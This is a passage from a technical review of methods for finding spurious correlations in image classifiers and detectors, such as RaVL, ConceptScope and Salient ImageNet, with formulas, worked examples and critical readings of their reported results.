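3. It clusters the regions from all the images by cosine distance, using k-medoids, which resembles k-means but takes an actual region as the centre of each cluster. The silhouette score sets the number of clusters.
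4. It discards clusters that seem to have little influence on the model's errors.
5. It ranks the remaining clusters by how much accuracy changes when an image contains a region from the cluster.

The fourth step uses the cluster influence score. For a cluster *c* and a class *y*, RaVL collects the set *E* of misclassified images of that class that contain a region from the cluster. It does this only for classes on which the model is less accurate when such a region is present. In each image *i*, it then finds the region *r*_i that best matches the wrong class the model chose. The score is the share of images in which that region belongs to the cluster:

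*H*_c(*y*) = (1/|*E*|) Σ_i 1{*r*_i ∈ *c*}

The cluster's final score is its highest value for any class, and RaVL discards clusters that score below 0.25. Suppose the model misclassifies 12 bees on flowers, mostly as butterflies. If the flower is the best match for the wrong class in 9 of the 12 images, the flower cluster scores 0.75 and RaVL keeps it.

This step matters because core features also affect accuracy. A model should recognise more bees when the bee is clearly visible, so a cluster of clear bee pictures could show a large gap in accuracy. But a bee seldom matches "butterfly" better than the rest of the image does, so its cluster should have a low influence score.

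The last step uses the cluster performance gap:

*G*_c(*y*) = *w*_y × (*p*_in − *p*_out)

*w*_y = 2 × min(*n*_in, *n*_out) / (*n*_in + *n*_out)

Here *p*_in is the accuracy on the *n*_in images of class *y* that contain a region from the cluster, and *p*_out is the accuracy on the *n*_out images that don't. The weight is 1 when half the images of a class contain the feature. It is only 0.02 when one image in a hundred does, so a single odd image has little effect. For a cluster of flowers, the calculation might look like this:

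| Class | With flowers | Without flowers | Weight | Difference in accuracy | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 30 images, 90% correct | 70 images, 50% correct | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Bee | 20 images, 40% correct | 80 images, 80% correct | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.16 |

RaVL adds the absolute values of the two gaps, which gives 0.40. The signs are still worth checking, because a feature that made both classes harder to recognise could have the same total. Here, flowers help the model with butterflies and hurt it with bees, as one would expect if it associates flowers with butterflies.

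### Tests on planted correlations

Varma and colleagues tested RaVL on 654 models fine-tuned on data with a planted correlation. For 291 of them, the spurious feature was a red rectangle added to pictures of digits or clothes, mostly in one class. The other 363 were fine-tuned on COCO photographs selected so that, for example, people and couches usually appeared together. To ensure that the models had learned the correlation, the team kept only those whose accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the linked class when the feature was missing, and on at least one other class when it was present.

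Precision-at-10 here is the share of the ten regions closest to the centre of the top cluster that contain the planted feature. The columns show the results, in per cent, for models in which both drops in accuracy reached a given size:

| Method | 10 points or more (654 models) | 20 or more (369) | 30 or more (234) | 40 or more (168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaVL | 61.8 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| Spurious-aware detection | 20.0 | 25.3 | 32.1 | 42.0 |
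| Domino | 17.1 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| GEORGE | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| Single-direction method | 20.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Random order | 21.2 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 12.5 |

The team reports that RaVL improved on the "closest baseline" by 191% (61.8 vs. 21.2), but that baseline was random order, which none of the older methods beat across all 654 models. The most useful comparison is with spurious-aware detection, an earlier method that also compares accuracy with and without a feature. RaVL scored slightly more than twice as high as that method on the strongest correlations. Domino, GEORGE and the single-direction method were designed for whole images, and the team adapted them by supplying region embeddings, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they perform their intended task.

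The test was also easier than real use because, for the COCO photographs, the team gave every method the true boxes around the objects. A developer would usually have to use quarters of the image or proposed boxes, which might cut a flower in half or combine it with the insect on top of it. Even with the true boxes, RaVL scored only 46.0 on the 171 COCO models based on the smaller of two CLIP networks.

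Varma and colleagues used the same 171 models to measure what each part of the ranking contributed. Ranking by the unweighted accuracy gap gave a precision-at-10 of 21.2. Adding the weight raised this to 40.9, and adding the influence score raised it to 46.0. For the strongest correlations, the three figures were 55.0, 66.7 and 83.3, so the influence score helped more there.

RaVL did less well in a later comparison on another task. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that predict which images a CLIP model ranks in the top 5% for a query such as "jewelry". Its method captions the images and looks for words that are unusually common or rare among the top-ranked ones. With 16 features, it predicted the top jewellery images with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.69 and 0.74 for two adaptations of RaVL and 0.73 for a simplified version of Domino. This result does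 not contradict the earlier test, because both RaVL adaptations cut the images into quarters and predicting a ranking is a different problem from explaining classification errors.

### Finds in existing models

Varma and colleagues also applied RaVL to 12 existing models without planted biases. Ten of them classified photographs from SUN397, a collection of 397 kinds of scene, and a separate network proposed the regions. For one version of CLIP, RaVL found a cluster of shop signs. The model's accuracy on fast-food restaurants was 48.2 percentage points higher when such a sign was visible. Other versions were more accurate on indoor pubs when people were visible (24.3 points), restaurant patios when chairs were visible (23.3 points) and outdoor chicken coops when plants and fences were visible (18.3 points).

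Some of these features may not be spurious. A sign may name the restaurant, and a person would probably use it too. Images with signs may also be easier to classify for other reasons, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the model relies on the signs.

The other two models were versions of PubMedCLIP, which its developers fine-tuned on medical images. One of them was 15.3 percentage points more accurate on X-rays of enlarged hearts when metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible. This finding needs more support because the model recognised only 14.0% of the enlarged hearts overall, and the labels came from another X-ray model, so some may have been wrong. The team also used only X-rays on which radiologists had marked a foreign object, so clips were probably more common than in ordinary practice.

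After RaVL finds a spurious cluster, it can fine-tune the model again. The new loss pushes the spurious regions away from the class names they had become linked to and pulls each image's other regions towards the right class name. On 106 COCO models for which RaVL's precision-at-10 was above 80%, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.8%, compared with 31.0% for standard fine-tuning and 37.7% for fine-tuning that sampled the rare groups more often.

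Varma and colleagues point out that the method isn't designed for cues that affect the whole image, such as brightness. Every region would contain the cue, so there would be no separate cluster to rank.

### Removing part of an image

RaVL estimates a region's effect by comparing different images. A program can also remove part of one image and measure how the prediction changes. This is easiest with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The network can process any number of tokens, so the program can leave one out. With a convolutional network, the program has to fill the gap with something, such as a black square, which can itself change the prediction.

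Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used a network that divides each image into 196 patches. They removed one token at a time and measured how much the network's confidence in the correct class fell:

Δ_k = *p* − *p*_(−k)

Here *p* is the confidence with all the tokens and *p*_(−k) is the confidence without token *k*. The team then compared the tokens outside the box around the object with those inside it, using two indices:

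average index = (average Δ outside the box) / (average Δ inside the box)

maximum index = (largest Δ outside the box) / (largest Δ inside the box)

A value above 1 means that the area outside the box had more influence than the object. For example, if removing one token of a watermark outside the box lowers the confidence by 0.12, and the largest drop from removing a token on the object is 0.08, the maximum index is 0.12/0.08, or 1.5. If the average drop in the same photograph is 0.001 outside the box and 0.004 inside, the average index is only 0.25. The maximum index is better at exposing a small but strong cue, and it did pick out watermarked ImageNet photographs.

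Kang and colleagues calculated both indices for 38,775 ImageNet photographs, after excluding those in which the box covered nearly the whole image. They compared three networks with the same architecture but different training. One had learned from class labels, one was a DINO model, and the third (MAE) had learned by filling in hidden patches. These are the average results for images that all three networks classified correctly and for images that at least one got wrong:

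| Network | Maximum index, all correct | Maximum index, at least one wrong | Average index, all correct | Average index, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

DINO relied least on the area outside the box. The team also concluded that misclassified images contain more spurious features. The maximum index supports this conclusion, but the average index was lower on the harder images for two of the three networks.

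A high index isn't always a sign of bias. Among the correctly classified images, the same three classes had the highest maximum index for every network: space bars, ice hockey pucks and ping-pong balls. Some of these objects cover only one token. A box around a space bar also leaves out the rest of the keyboard, but the keyboard is reasonable evidence that the space bar is there. Tissue outside the breast is harder to justify as a cue, and the team showed mammograms in which networks trained to classify breast masses gave weight to it.

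Kang and colleagues did not test the indices on known biases. As a partial check, they added noise either to the object or to everything else and calculated a similar ratio from the drops in confidence. The two methods agreed on whether the ratio was above 1 for 59.5% to 79.5% of the images, depending on the network and index. Removing single tokens can miss a cue that covers several tokens, because the remaining ones may be enough for the network to recognise the cue.

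*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) clusters the patches within an image by their embeddings, hides one cluster at a time from a CLIP model, and measures how far the image's similarity to a class name falls. For example, if hiding the water lowers the similarity from 0.30 to 0.22 and hiding the bird lowers it from 0.30 to 0.28, the water accounts for 80% of the total drop. The paper then checks whether the important regions overlap mainly with the object or with the background.

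By this measure, the background was responsible for only 9.1% of a CLIP model's errors on ImageNet. Confusion between similar classes, such as chimpanzees and siamangs, accounted for 46.6%. The team also examined CounterAnimals, which divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set to test how models perform on unusual backgrounds. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background's share of the errors was almost the same (6.2% and 7.3%).

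These shares may be too low, since the background can tip a close decision even when the object has more influence overall. They also depend on the images. The background's share of the errors rose to 15.6% when the team used an image editor to place objects in new settings, and to 33.9% when they also made the objects smaller.

### Exploring the errors of an object detector

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, so its errors already have a region. A false positive is a box around something that isn't the target object, and a false negative is an object the detector missed. *VISLIX* groups both kinds of error using its joined embeddings of each box and a window twice as large. It averages each embedding over three slightly different crops, compresses the result to ten dimensions with UMAP, and looks for dense clusters.

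VISLIX then generates an explanation for each cluster. A vision-language model answers preset questions about each error, such as what the weather is or whether something blocks the view. A language model, GPT-3.5, generates up to ten follow-up questions and summarises the answers. The user sees the clusters on a map, where darker areas contain more errors. Clicking a cluster shows its images, explanation, precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector found). The user can also create a new slice by selecting an area of the map or typing a description.

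Six engineers and researchers who worked on driving systems each tried VISLIX for half an hour. For a car detector, it showed them a cluster of errors at airports and another involving motorcycles, where precision was only 0.12. For a person detector, one expert noticed a dense area that the algorithm had not marked as a cluster. Many images there showed people with horses, and precision was 0.32.

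Another expert suspected that snow caused problems for the car detector and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The resulting slice had five false positives, eight false negatives and, judging by its precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.27, only three correct detections. VISLIX starts each slice from errors, so low precision and recall are partly a result of the method. To find out whether snow is a problem, a developer would have to collect all the snowy images and count the cars that the detector found in them.

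The experts saved eight slices for the person detector, and the team trained the detector for one more round on training images that resembled those slices. Its mean average precision, a standard summary of precision and recall, rose from 0.754 to 0.788. Another round on the original training images lowered it to 0.727. The team seems to have measured the improvement on the same images that produced the slices, so the gain may be smaller on new images.

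The written explanations were less reliable than the clusters. VISLIX's explanation for one group of errors by a dog detector was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for part of a dog. More likely, the detector had boxed only part of the dog, or something was covering the dog. Two of the experts also found some explanations superficial.

### Testing written hypotheses on regions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, reverse the order and write the descriptions first. A language model proposes conditions under which a detector might fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". It draws some of them from general knowledge and others from descriptions of regions in the dataset. A vision-language model then looks at each region and answers whether it fits the description. The method turns the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" into a matching score between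 0 and 1:

*c* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no))

If the raw scores are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the matching score is about 0.88.

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as regions match the hypothesis more closely. GH-ESD takes the regions with a matching score above 0.5, sorts them by score, and slides a window along the list. It fits a straight line to the errors in each window and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. For example, if the error rate rises from 30% at a score of 0.7 to 50% at 0.9, the slope is 1 and the hypothesis passes. A window can contain as few as five regions, so some steep lines will occur by chance. A stricter version that tests for statistical significance did about as well, with an F1 score of 0.78 compared with 0.77.

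To test GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from about 12,000 photographs. They ran four detectors on the images, and three researchers sorted the errors into 21 slices, such as dumpsters that look like trucks. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours checking which errors belonged to which slice. GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for the team's adaptation of FACTS. It scored 0.62 with only the hypotheses from general knowledge and 0.21 with only those from the dataset, so most of its success came from knowledge about the task already encoded in the language model.

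The benchmark is easier than ordinary use because the team replaced every error outside the 21 slices with the correct answer. A real detector makes many other mistakes, which could hide a pattern or create a false one.

GH-ESD also proposed fewer slices than HiBug2 (102 vs. 3,666), and 74% of its slices matched a true slice in meaning, compared with 36% for HiBug2. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses, also judged the matches.

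In a separate test on image segmentation, where a model outlines each object, the average precision-at-10 was 0.805 across another 21 slices. Only one slice, surfboards on land, scored zero. The model missed these surfboards because it associated surfboards with water. This slice was one of the few that clearly resembled a spurious correlation, since most of the others involved problems such as overlapping objects or unclear edges.

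The team then used one slice, bicycles partly hidden by people, to improve a bicycle detector. They defined groups by the matching scores for this slice and fine-tuned the detector with extra weight on groups that had a high loss. Its mean average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. But the weighted fine-tuning also used a learning rate five times as high, which sets how far each training step changes the network, so the slice may not explain the whole difference.

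GH-ESD also did well on the standard bias datasets, with a precision-at-10 of 1.0 on Waterbirds and CelebA and 0.69 on the hardest version of NICO++, where FACTS scored 0.62. But the task description that the team gave the language model for NICO++ listed all six contexts, and the one for Waterbirds mentioned that the birds had been moved onto different backgrounds. A developer looking for an unknown bias could not provide such strong hints about the spurious features.

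## Ranking images by a single internal feature

Most of the methods so far start from a classifier's errors, so they can't find a bias that causes no errors in the test set. In ImageNet's training images, for example, hummingbird feeders appear only in photographs of hummingbirds. If the same is true of the test images, a network that classifies every feeder as a hummingbird will classify all the images with feeders correctly. It will make a mistake only when someone gives it a picture of a feeder with no hummingbird.

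In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) noticed this gap in an earlier method that looked for features associated with errors. They instead start from the features that raise a class's score and have people decide which of them belong to the class.

### Judging features instead of images

Each feature is one of the 2,048 numbers in the penultimate-layer embedding of a ResNet-50. In an ordinary network, the pattern a feature responds to is often hard to identify. Singla and Feizi therefore used an adversarially trained network, which learns from images altered slightly to cause errors. Such a network is less accurate on normal images, but its features more often match patterns that people recognise.

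For each class *i*, they rank the features by

importance(*i*, *j*) = (average of feature *j* over images predicted as class *i*) × *w*_ij

where *w*_ij is the weight that connects feature *j* to the class score. A feature with an average of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the score on average. The calculation doesn't use errors at all.

The team had workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, label the five most important features for each of 232 ImageNet classes. For each feature, the workers saw the five images of the class that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and copies of the images altered to strengthen the response. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers two things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the feature responded to the wires. Five workers judged whether each feature was part of the main object,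 a separate object or the background, and the majority answer determined whether it counted as core or spurious.

They judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For space bars, miniskirts and seat belts, all five features were spurious.

Researchers can then extend these judgements to images that nobody has checked. For each feature, the team took the 65 images that activated it most, out of about 1,300 training images in an ImageNet class. Workers compared the top five with the bottom five, and for 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers saw the same cue in both sets. The resulting collection has 52,521 images with rough masks for core and spurious features.

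To test whether ordinary networks rely on these features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the masked areas. A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core feature, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is easy to meet because it can compare the most influential spurious feature with the least influential core one.

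The method probably misses many spurious features. They were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so others may rank below the cut-off. Singla and Feizi also warn that the method may not work for cues without a clear location, such as gender.

### Sorting a class by its spurious features

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) extended the judgements to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and replaced the noise test with a comparison of real images. They point out that noise makes images unnatural, that the result depends on the amount of noise, and that some networks were trained on noisy images.

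They score each image by how strongly it shows the spurious features of its class:

spuriosity(*x*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ_i (*r*_i(*x*) − μ_i) / σ_i

Here *S* is the set of spurious features for the class, *r*_i(*x*) is the activation of feature *i* on image *x*, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. Suppose the only spurious feature for otters is rippling water, with a mean activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An image of an otter in a lake with an activation of 3 scores 2, and an image of an otter on a rock with an activation of 1 scores −2.

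Sorting a class by this score puts images with the cue at one end and images without it at the other. The spurious gap is the difference in accuracy between the two ends:

spurious gap = accuracy on the 10 highest images − accuracy on the 10 lowest images

The team measured the gap for 89 networks on the 357 classes with at least one spurious feature. All 89 were less accurate when those features were missing, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. The gap varied about three times as much between classes as between networks, and classes with a large gap in one network tended to have a large gap in others, with an average correlation of 0.69. The team concludes that a network's biases depend more on its training data than on how it was trained.

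However, all the networks were tested on the same images. If the ten lowest-scoring images in a class are difficult for some other reason, every network will show a gap. The highest- and lowest-scoring images can differ in more than the cue. For example, the lighters with low scores were much easier to see than those with high scores, which often showed a flame in the dark.

The gap also can't be measured if the cue is always present. If every otter in the test set were in water, the images at both ends of the ranking would show water, and the gap could be small even for a heavily biased network. People could still recognise water as a spurious feature, but the accuracy comparison would not show how much it mattered.

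The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes, so the cue made those images harder to classify. Accuracy on car wheels was 54.2 points lower when the spurious feature, the car's body, was prominent. A car body is a core feature for several other classes, so the network often chose one of those. Many of these images could reasonably have either label. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-scoring images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-scoring ones.

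To apply the method to new datasets without adversarial training on each one, the team kept the ImageNet features fixed and trained only a new final layer, which takes minutes. This revealed features that responded to the background on Waterbirds and to faces on a CelebA task with blond and brown hair. The images that most activated the face features showed people of similar skin colour. The team suspects that a classifier could fail on people with brown skin and blond hair, but did not measure this.

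### Cues that trigger a class on their own

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) look for spurious features that are enough on their own to make the network predict a class, which they call harmful. A feeder is harmful in this sense if a hummingbird detector reports a hummingbird when the image shows only the feeder. This is more serious than using the feeder as supporting evidence, which might never lead the detector to report a bird that isn't there.

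They also use an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but they combine its features instead of judging them one at a time. For a given class, they multiply each entry of the embedding by its weight in the final layer, which gives a list ψ(*x*) of contributions to the class score. Principal component analysis then finds the directions *v*_l in which these lists vary most among the training images of the class. The contribution of component *l* to the score is

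α_l(*x*) = (sum of the entries of *v*_l) × (*v*_l · (ψ(*x*) − ψ̄))

where ψ̄ is the average list for the class. The class score is the sum of all these contributions plus a constant. For example, suppose there are only two features, and on one image they contribute 3 and 1 more than average. With the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the components contribute 1.4 × 2.6 = 3.64 and 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. These add up to 4, the same total as before.

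The directions are at right angles to each other, so they tend to pick out different kinds of images. For hummingbirds, the second component responded to feeders, which were visible in 15% of the training images. By contrast, the five most important single features responded to images similar to one another. The Salient ImageNet approach missed the feeder.

To check whether a cue might be harmful, a program starts from a plain grey image and changes it to increase α_l. If the result shows a feeder but no bird, and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that classification. The team generated an image for each of the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten components whose images gave the highest confidence in the class.

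A machine learning researcher then reviewed these ten components for every class. The researcher saw each component's generated image, the five training images that activated it most, and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person checked the 337 components that the researcher had marked as spurious, and 322 remained.

The amount of human work in the three projects was:

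| | Salient ImageNet | Spuriosity Rankings | Neural PCA (Neuhaus et al.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Features judged | 1,160 | 5,000, including the earlier 1,160 | 10,000 |
| Training images shown per feature | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| People per feature | 5 | 5 | 1, plus a second for those marked spurious |
| Spurious features found | 160 in 93 classes | 630 in 357 classes | 322 in 233 classes |

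For Spuriosity Rankings, 137 workers made the 19,200 new judgements at $0.10 each, for a total of $1,920. Labelling the cues in all of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images would have cost far more. Neuhaus and colleagues found fewer spurious features, partly because their criteria were stricter.

They then looked for real photographs that showed only the cue. They sorted the nine million images in OpenImages, another public collection, by α_l and checked the 625 highest-ranked images that the network assigned to the class. They published only examples that did not contain the class object but that three ordinary networks also assigned to the class. All four networks classified graffiti as freight cars, eucalyptus plants as koalas, and feeders as hummingbirds, including some feeders with bees on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Water jets appear in photographs of both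 fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the networks misclassified many fountains as fireboats.

The team used such images to build Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. A network's score is the AUC for separating real images of a class from images that contain only the spurious feature, based on the predicted probability of the class. The adversarially trained network averaged 0.630, and ConvNeXt-L, a much more accurate network, averaged 0.803. A version of ConvNeXt-L pretrained on a larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes averaged 0.910. The larger ImageNet has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders, which should make those features less misleading.

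The scores are useful for comparing networks, but they don't measure how often such errors occur in practice. The set includes only photographs that at least two of four networks had already misclassified, so it leaves out the feeders that they classified sensibly.

Neuhaus and colleagues also tried removing the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class score. This raised the adversarially trained network's AUC to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. The gain was much smaller for ConvNeXt-L (from 0.803 to 0.819), perhaps because the team had found the components in a different network.

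### Concepts from a sparse autoencoder

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) removes the human judgement and looks for spurious features in the training data itself. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an embedding with a small number of active units from a large dictionary. Training rewards the network for reproducing the original embedding and penalises it for using many units at once, so many of the units each come to match a single visual concept, such as graffiti or a beach.

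The autoencoder has 32,768 units and works on 1,024-number CLIP embeddings of image patches. The team discarded units that never responded strongly and units that responded to too many images, which left 3,103. GPT-4o gave each a short name based on five images, at a total cost of about $7. The names are for the reader, and the rest of the method does not use them.

ConceptScope then sorts the concepts for each class into three types:

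1. It takes the 20 concepts with the highest average activation in the class.
2. It marks where each concept appears in a sample of 128 training images.
3. It hides the marked area, then keeps only that area, and measures how CLIP's similarity between the image and the class name changes.
4. It labels the concepts with the largest effect as target concepts and the others as context.
5. It labels a context concept as a bias concept if its average activation is at least one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts.

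Step 4 uses an alignment score, the average of two ratios:

necessity = similarity of the full image / similarity without the concept

sufficiency = similarity of the concept alone / similarity of the full image

For a freight car, hiding the train lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, and showing only the train raised it to 0.27. The ratios are 1.25 and 1.08, so the alignment score is about 1.17. Hiding the graffiti barely changed the similarity, and showing only the graffiti lowered it, so graffiti counts as context.

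CLIP may have biases that could make a spurious feature look like a target concept. To test this, Choi and Lim pasted albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP gave a higher similarity to albatrosses over the ocean (0.281) than over the forest (0.252). But the ocean's alignment score was only 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 1.05 to 1.15 for the bird, so ConceptScope still classified the ocean as context. The result is reassuring, but the test covers only one class.

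In ImageNet, the method found that about 75% of leatherback sea turtles were on beaches and only 15% were under water. It also linked bridegrooms to East Asian settings, and in SUN397 it linked ice rinks to New York. These "bias concepts" are spurious features of the data, and finding them does not show that any particular classifier relies on them. As a partial check, the team divided test images by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak. Across 34 networks, accuracy tended to be highest when both were strong, lower when only the target concept was strong, and lowest when both were weak. This is consistent with the networks relying on context, though images without the usual context may also be harder for other reasons.

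### ConceptScope's comparison with error-based methods

ConceptScope had a precision-at-10 of 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA, the same as FACTS and ViG-Bias. The differences were larger on NICO++:

| Method | 75% correlation | 90% correlation | 95% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| FACTS | 55.0 | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| ViG-Bias | 60.0 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| ConceptScope | 72.9 | 73.1 | 74.0 |

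The figures for the older methods are those quoted earlier from the ViG-Bias paper. ConceptScope's figures are averages over four autoencoders, whose results varied little.

ConceptScope had an easier task than the older methods in one respect. For each bias concept of the other classes, it returned the ten test images that activated that concept most, so it only had to recognise a context such as rocks or water. The older methods had to use a classifier's behaviour to work out which images belonged together. ConceptScope would return the same images even for a classifier that ignored the background, so its higher score doesn't mean it is better at detecting what a classifier relies on.

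The comparison also didn't test the situation that motivated the method, a test set with no bias-conflicting images. Choi and Lim argue that error-based methods fail in that case, but the NICO++ test set had 50 images for every combination of class and context, and the Waterbirds test set was balanced between land and water. A test set with the same correlation as the training data would have been more informative.

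The quality of the concepts also limits the method. When the team used single units to detect labelled attributes, the average F1 score was 0.78 for the backgrounds in Waterbirds but only 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for emotions, which CLIP may represent less well. The masks have only 16 × 16 cells, so small objects are hard to isolate. For medical images, Choi and Lim recommend training a new autoencoder, possibly on a different embedding.

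### Correcting errors inside the network

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) use the classifier's errors to rank concepts instead of images. They reason that a waterbird the network misses still looks like a waterbird, so the network probably missed it because the image lacked water. A landbird mistaken for a waterbird doesn't have a waterbird's features, so water in the image probably caused the error.

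The method needs a trained classifier and a held-out set with class labels. For each class, it cuts patches from the images that the classifier assigns to that class and computes their activations at the last layer before the final one. These are never negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates each patch's activations *a* as a sum of a few concepts:

*a* ≈ *u*_1 *w*_1 + *u*_2 *w*_2 + … + *u*_r *w*_r

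The vectors *w* are the concepts, and the amounts *u* can't be negative. A concept is active in an image if its amount is above zero.

For each misclassified image, the method changes the activations in the direction that reduces the loss, while leaving the network's weights alone:

*a*′ = *a* − *d* × (gradient of the loss with respect to *a*)

The method sets any negative values to zero, recalculates the amounts, and checks which concepts have become active or inactive. A concept's bias score is the average of the increase in the share of false negatives where it is active and the decrease in the share of false positives where it is active. Suppose a water concept is active in 10% of missed waterbirds before the change and 80% after it, while its share among landbirds mistaken for waterbirds falls from 90% to 40%. Its bias score is (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6.

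On Waterbirds, concepts with scores above 0.55 mostly responded to the background, which filled more than 80% of their top-activating patches on average. The team set the threshold at 0.55 and found about four such concepts per network. Removing them from the activations raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%.

The results were weaker on CelebA. Many of the method's concepts responded to hair, lips or eyes, and their average correlation with gender was only 0.163, compared with 0.124 for the other concepts. Gender affects many parts of a face, and Vitry and colleagues suspect that small patches can't capture it as one concept. Removing the method's concepts still raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%, perhaps because features such as long hair carry some information about gender.

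On coloured digits, the concepts matched the colours well, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the held-out set. The team thinks colour and shape were too closely mixed in the activations to separate. The threshold also produced false alarms, with an average of 1.4 to 2.1 "bias" concepts found in networks trained on digits whose colours had no link with the class. None of these scored above 0.7, so a higher threshold would have excluded them, but it might also miss real biases.

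Because the score depends on both kinds of error, the method doesn't address biases that cause no errors. The team says the method works best with plenty of misclassified images, and that an accurate classifier may need specially collected test images. The cue also has to appear in the held-out set, or the factorisation can't turn it into a concept.

### Strong links between features that rarely occur together

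Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for spurious features in the connections inside a vision transformer. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reproduces part of the transformer's computation at each layer using a small number of active features. Once it is trained, its weights show how strongly a feature *s* in an early layer can affect a feature *t* in a later one:

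link(*s*, *t*) = (output weights of *s*, added over the layers in between) · (input weights of *t*)

These links don't depend on any particular image. To find spurious features for a class, the team picks the later feature with the most influence on the class score and examines the earlier features linked to it. It then counts how often each pair is active together in images of the class from ImageNet and two other collections. This gives three types of feature:

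| Link to the class feature | Active together | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Often | Core feature |
| Weak | Often | Common, but of little use for telling classes apart |
| Strong | Rarely | Spurious feature |

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the method identified graffiti as a spurious feature for freight cars and bird feeders as one for hummingbirds, in agreement with Neuhaus and colleagues. The paper shows results for only these two classes and does not report how many of the proposed features were spurious, so the method's accuracy is unknown.

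The rule would likely mistake a spurious feature for a core feature if it appears in most images of a class. For example, water would probably pass as a core feature of waterbirds if the co-occurrence counts came from the Waterbirds training set. Combining several image collections reduces this risk only if they don't share the same correlation. ConceptScope uses nearly the opposite rule, flagging a context concept only when it is unusually common.

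Second, a strong link between features that are rarely active together may be meaningless. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated features can have large weights between them because they share an internal channel, so they normally multiply each link by how often the two features are active together. In a test on 50 ImageNet classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22% when they set the ten features with the strongest adjusted links to their average values. It fell only to 48% when they used the unadjusted links to choose the features. The adjusted links therefore identify important features more reliably, but the adjustment also weakens the links of rare features, which are the ones the search is meant to find.

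The team also used the transcoder to reduce a known bias in a Waterbirds classifier built on CLIP. They compared the features that were influential in images with water backgrounds with those that were influential in images with land backgrounds, and neutralised the features that appeared in only one set. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the two groups with water backgrounds, so worst-group accuracy could be lower than 71%. The procedure also requires knowing each image's background, so it can't discover a bias that a developer hasn't already identified.

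## Clustering heatmaps

A cluster of similar images may share many features that never affected the classifier. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) therefore groups images by their heatmaps. It puts two photographs together if the classifier relied on the same area in both, even if they look different. SpRAy doesn't use classification errors, so it can find a bias that causes no errors in the test set. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and applied it to a horse classifier with such a bias.

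### The horse classifier

The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type that uses statistical summaries of small image patches instead of a neural network. The team trained it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. Its average precision for horses, a measure of how well it ranks images with horses above those without, was 80.5%. A neural network scored 81.6%, so the test results gave no reason to suspect either model.

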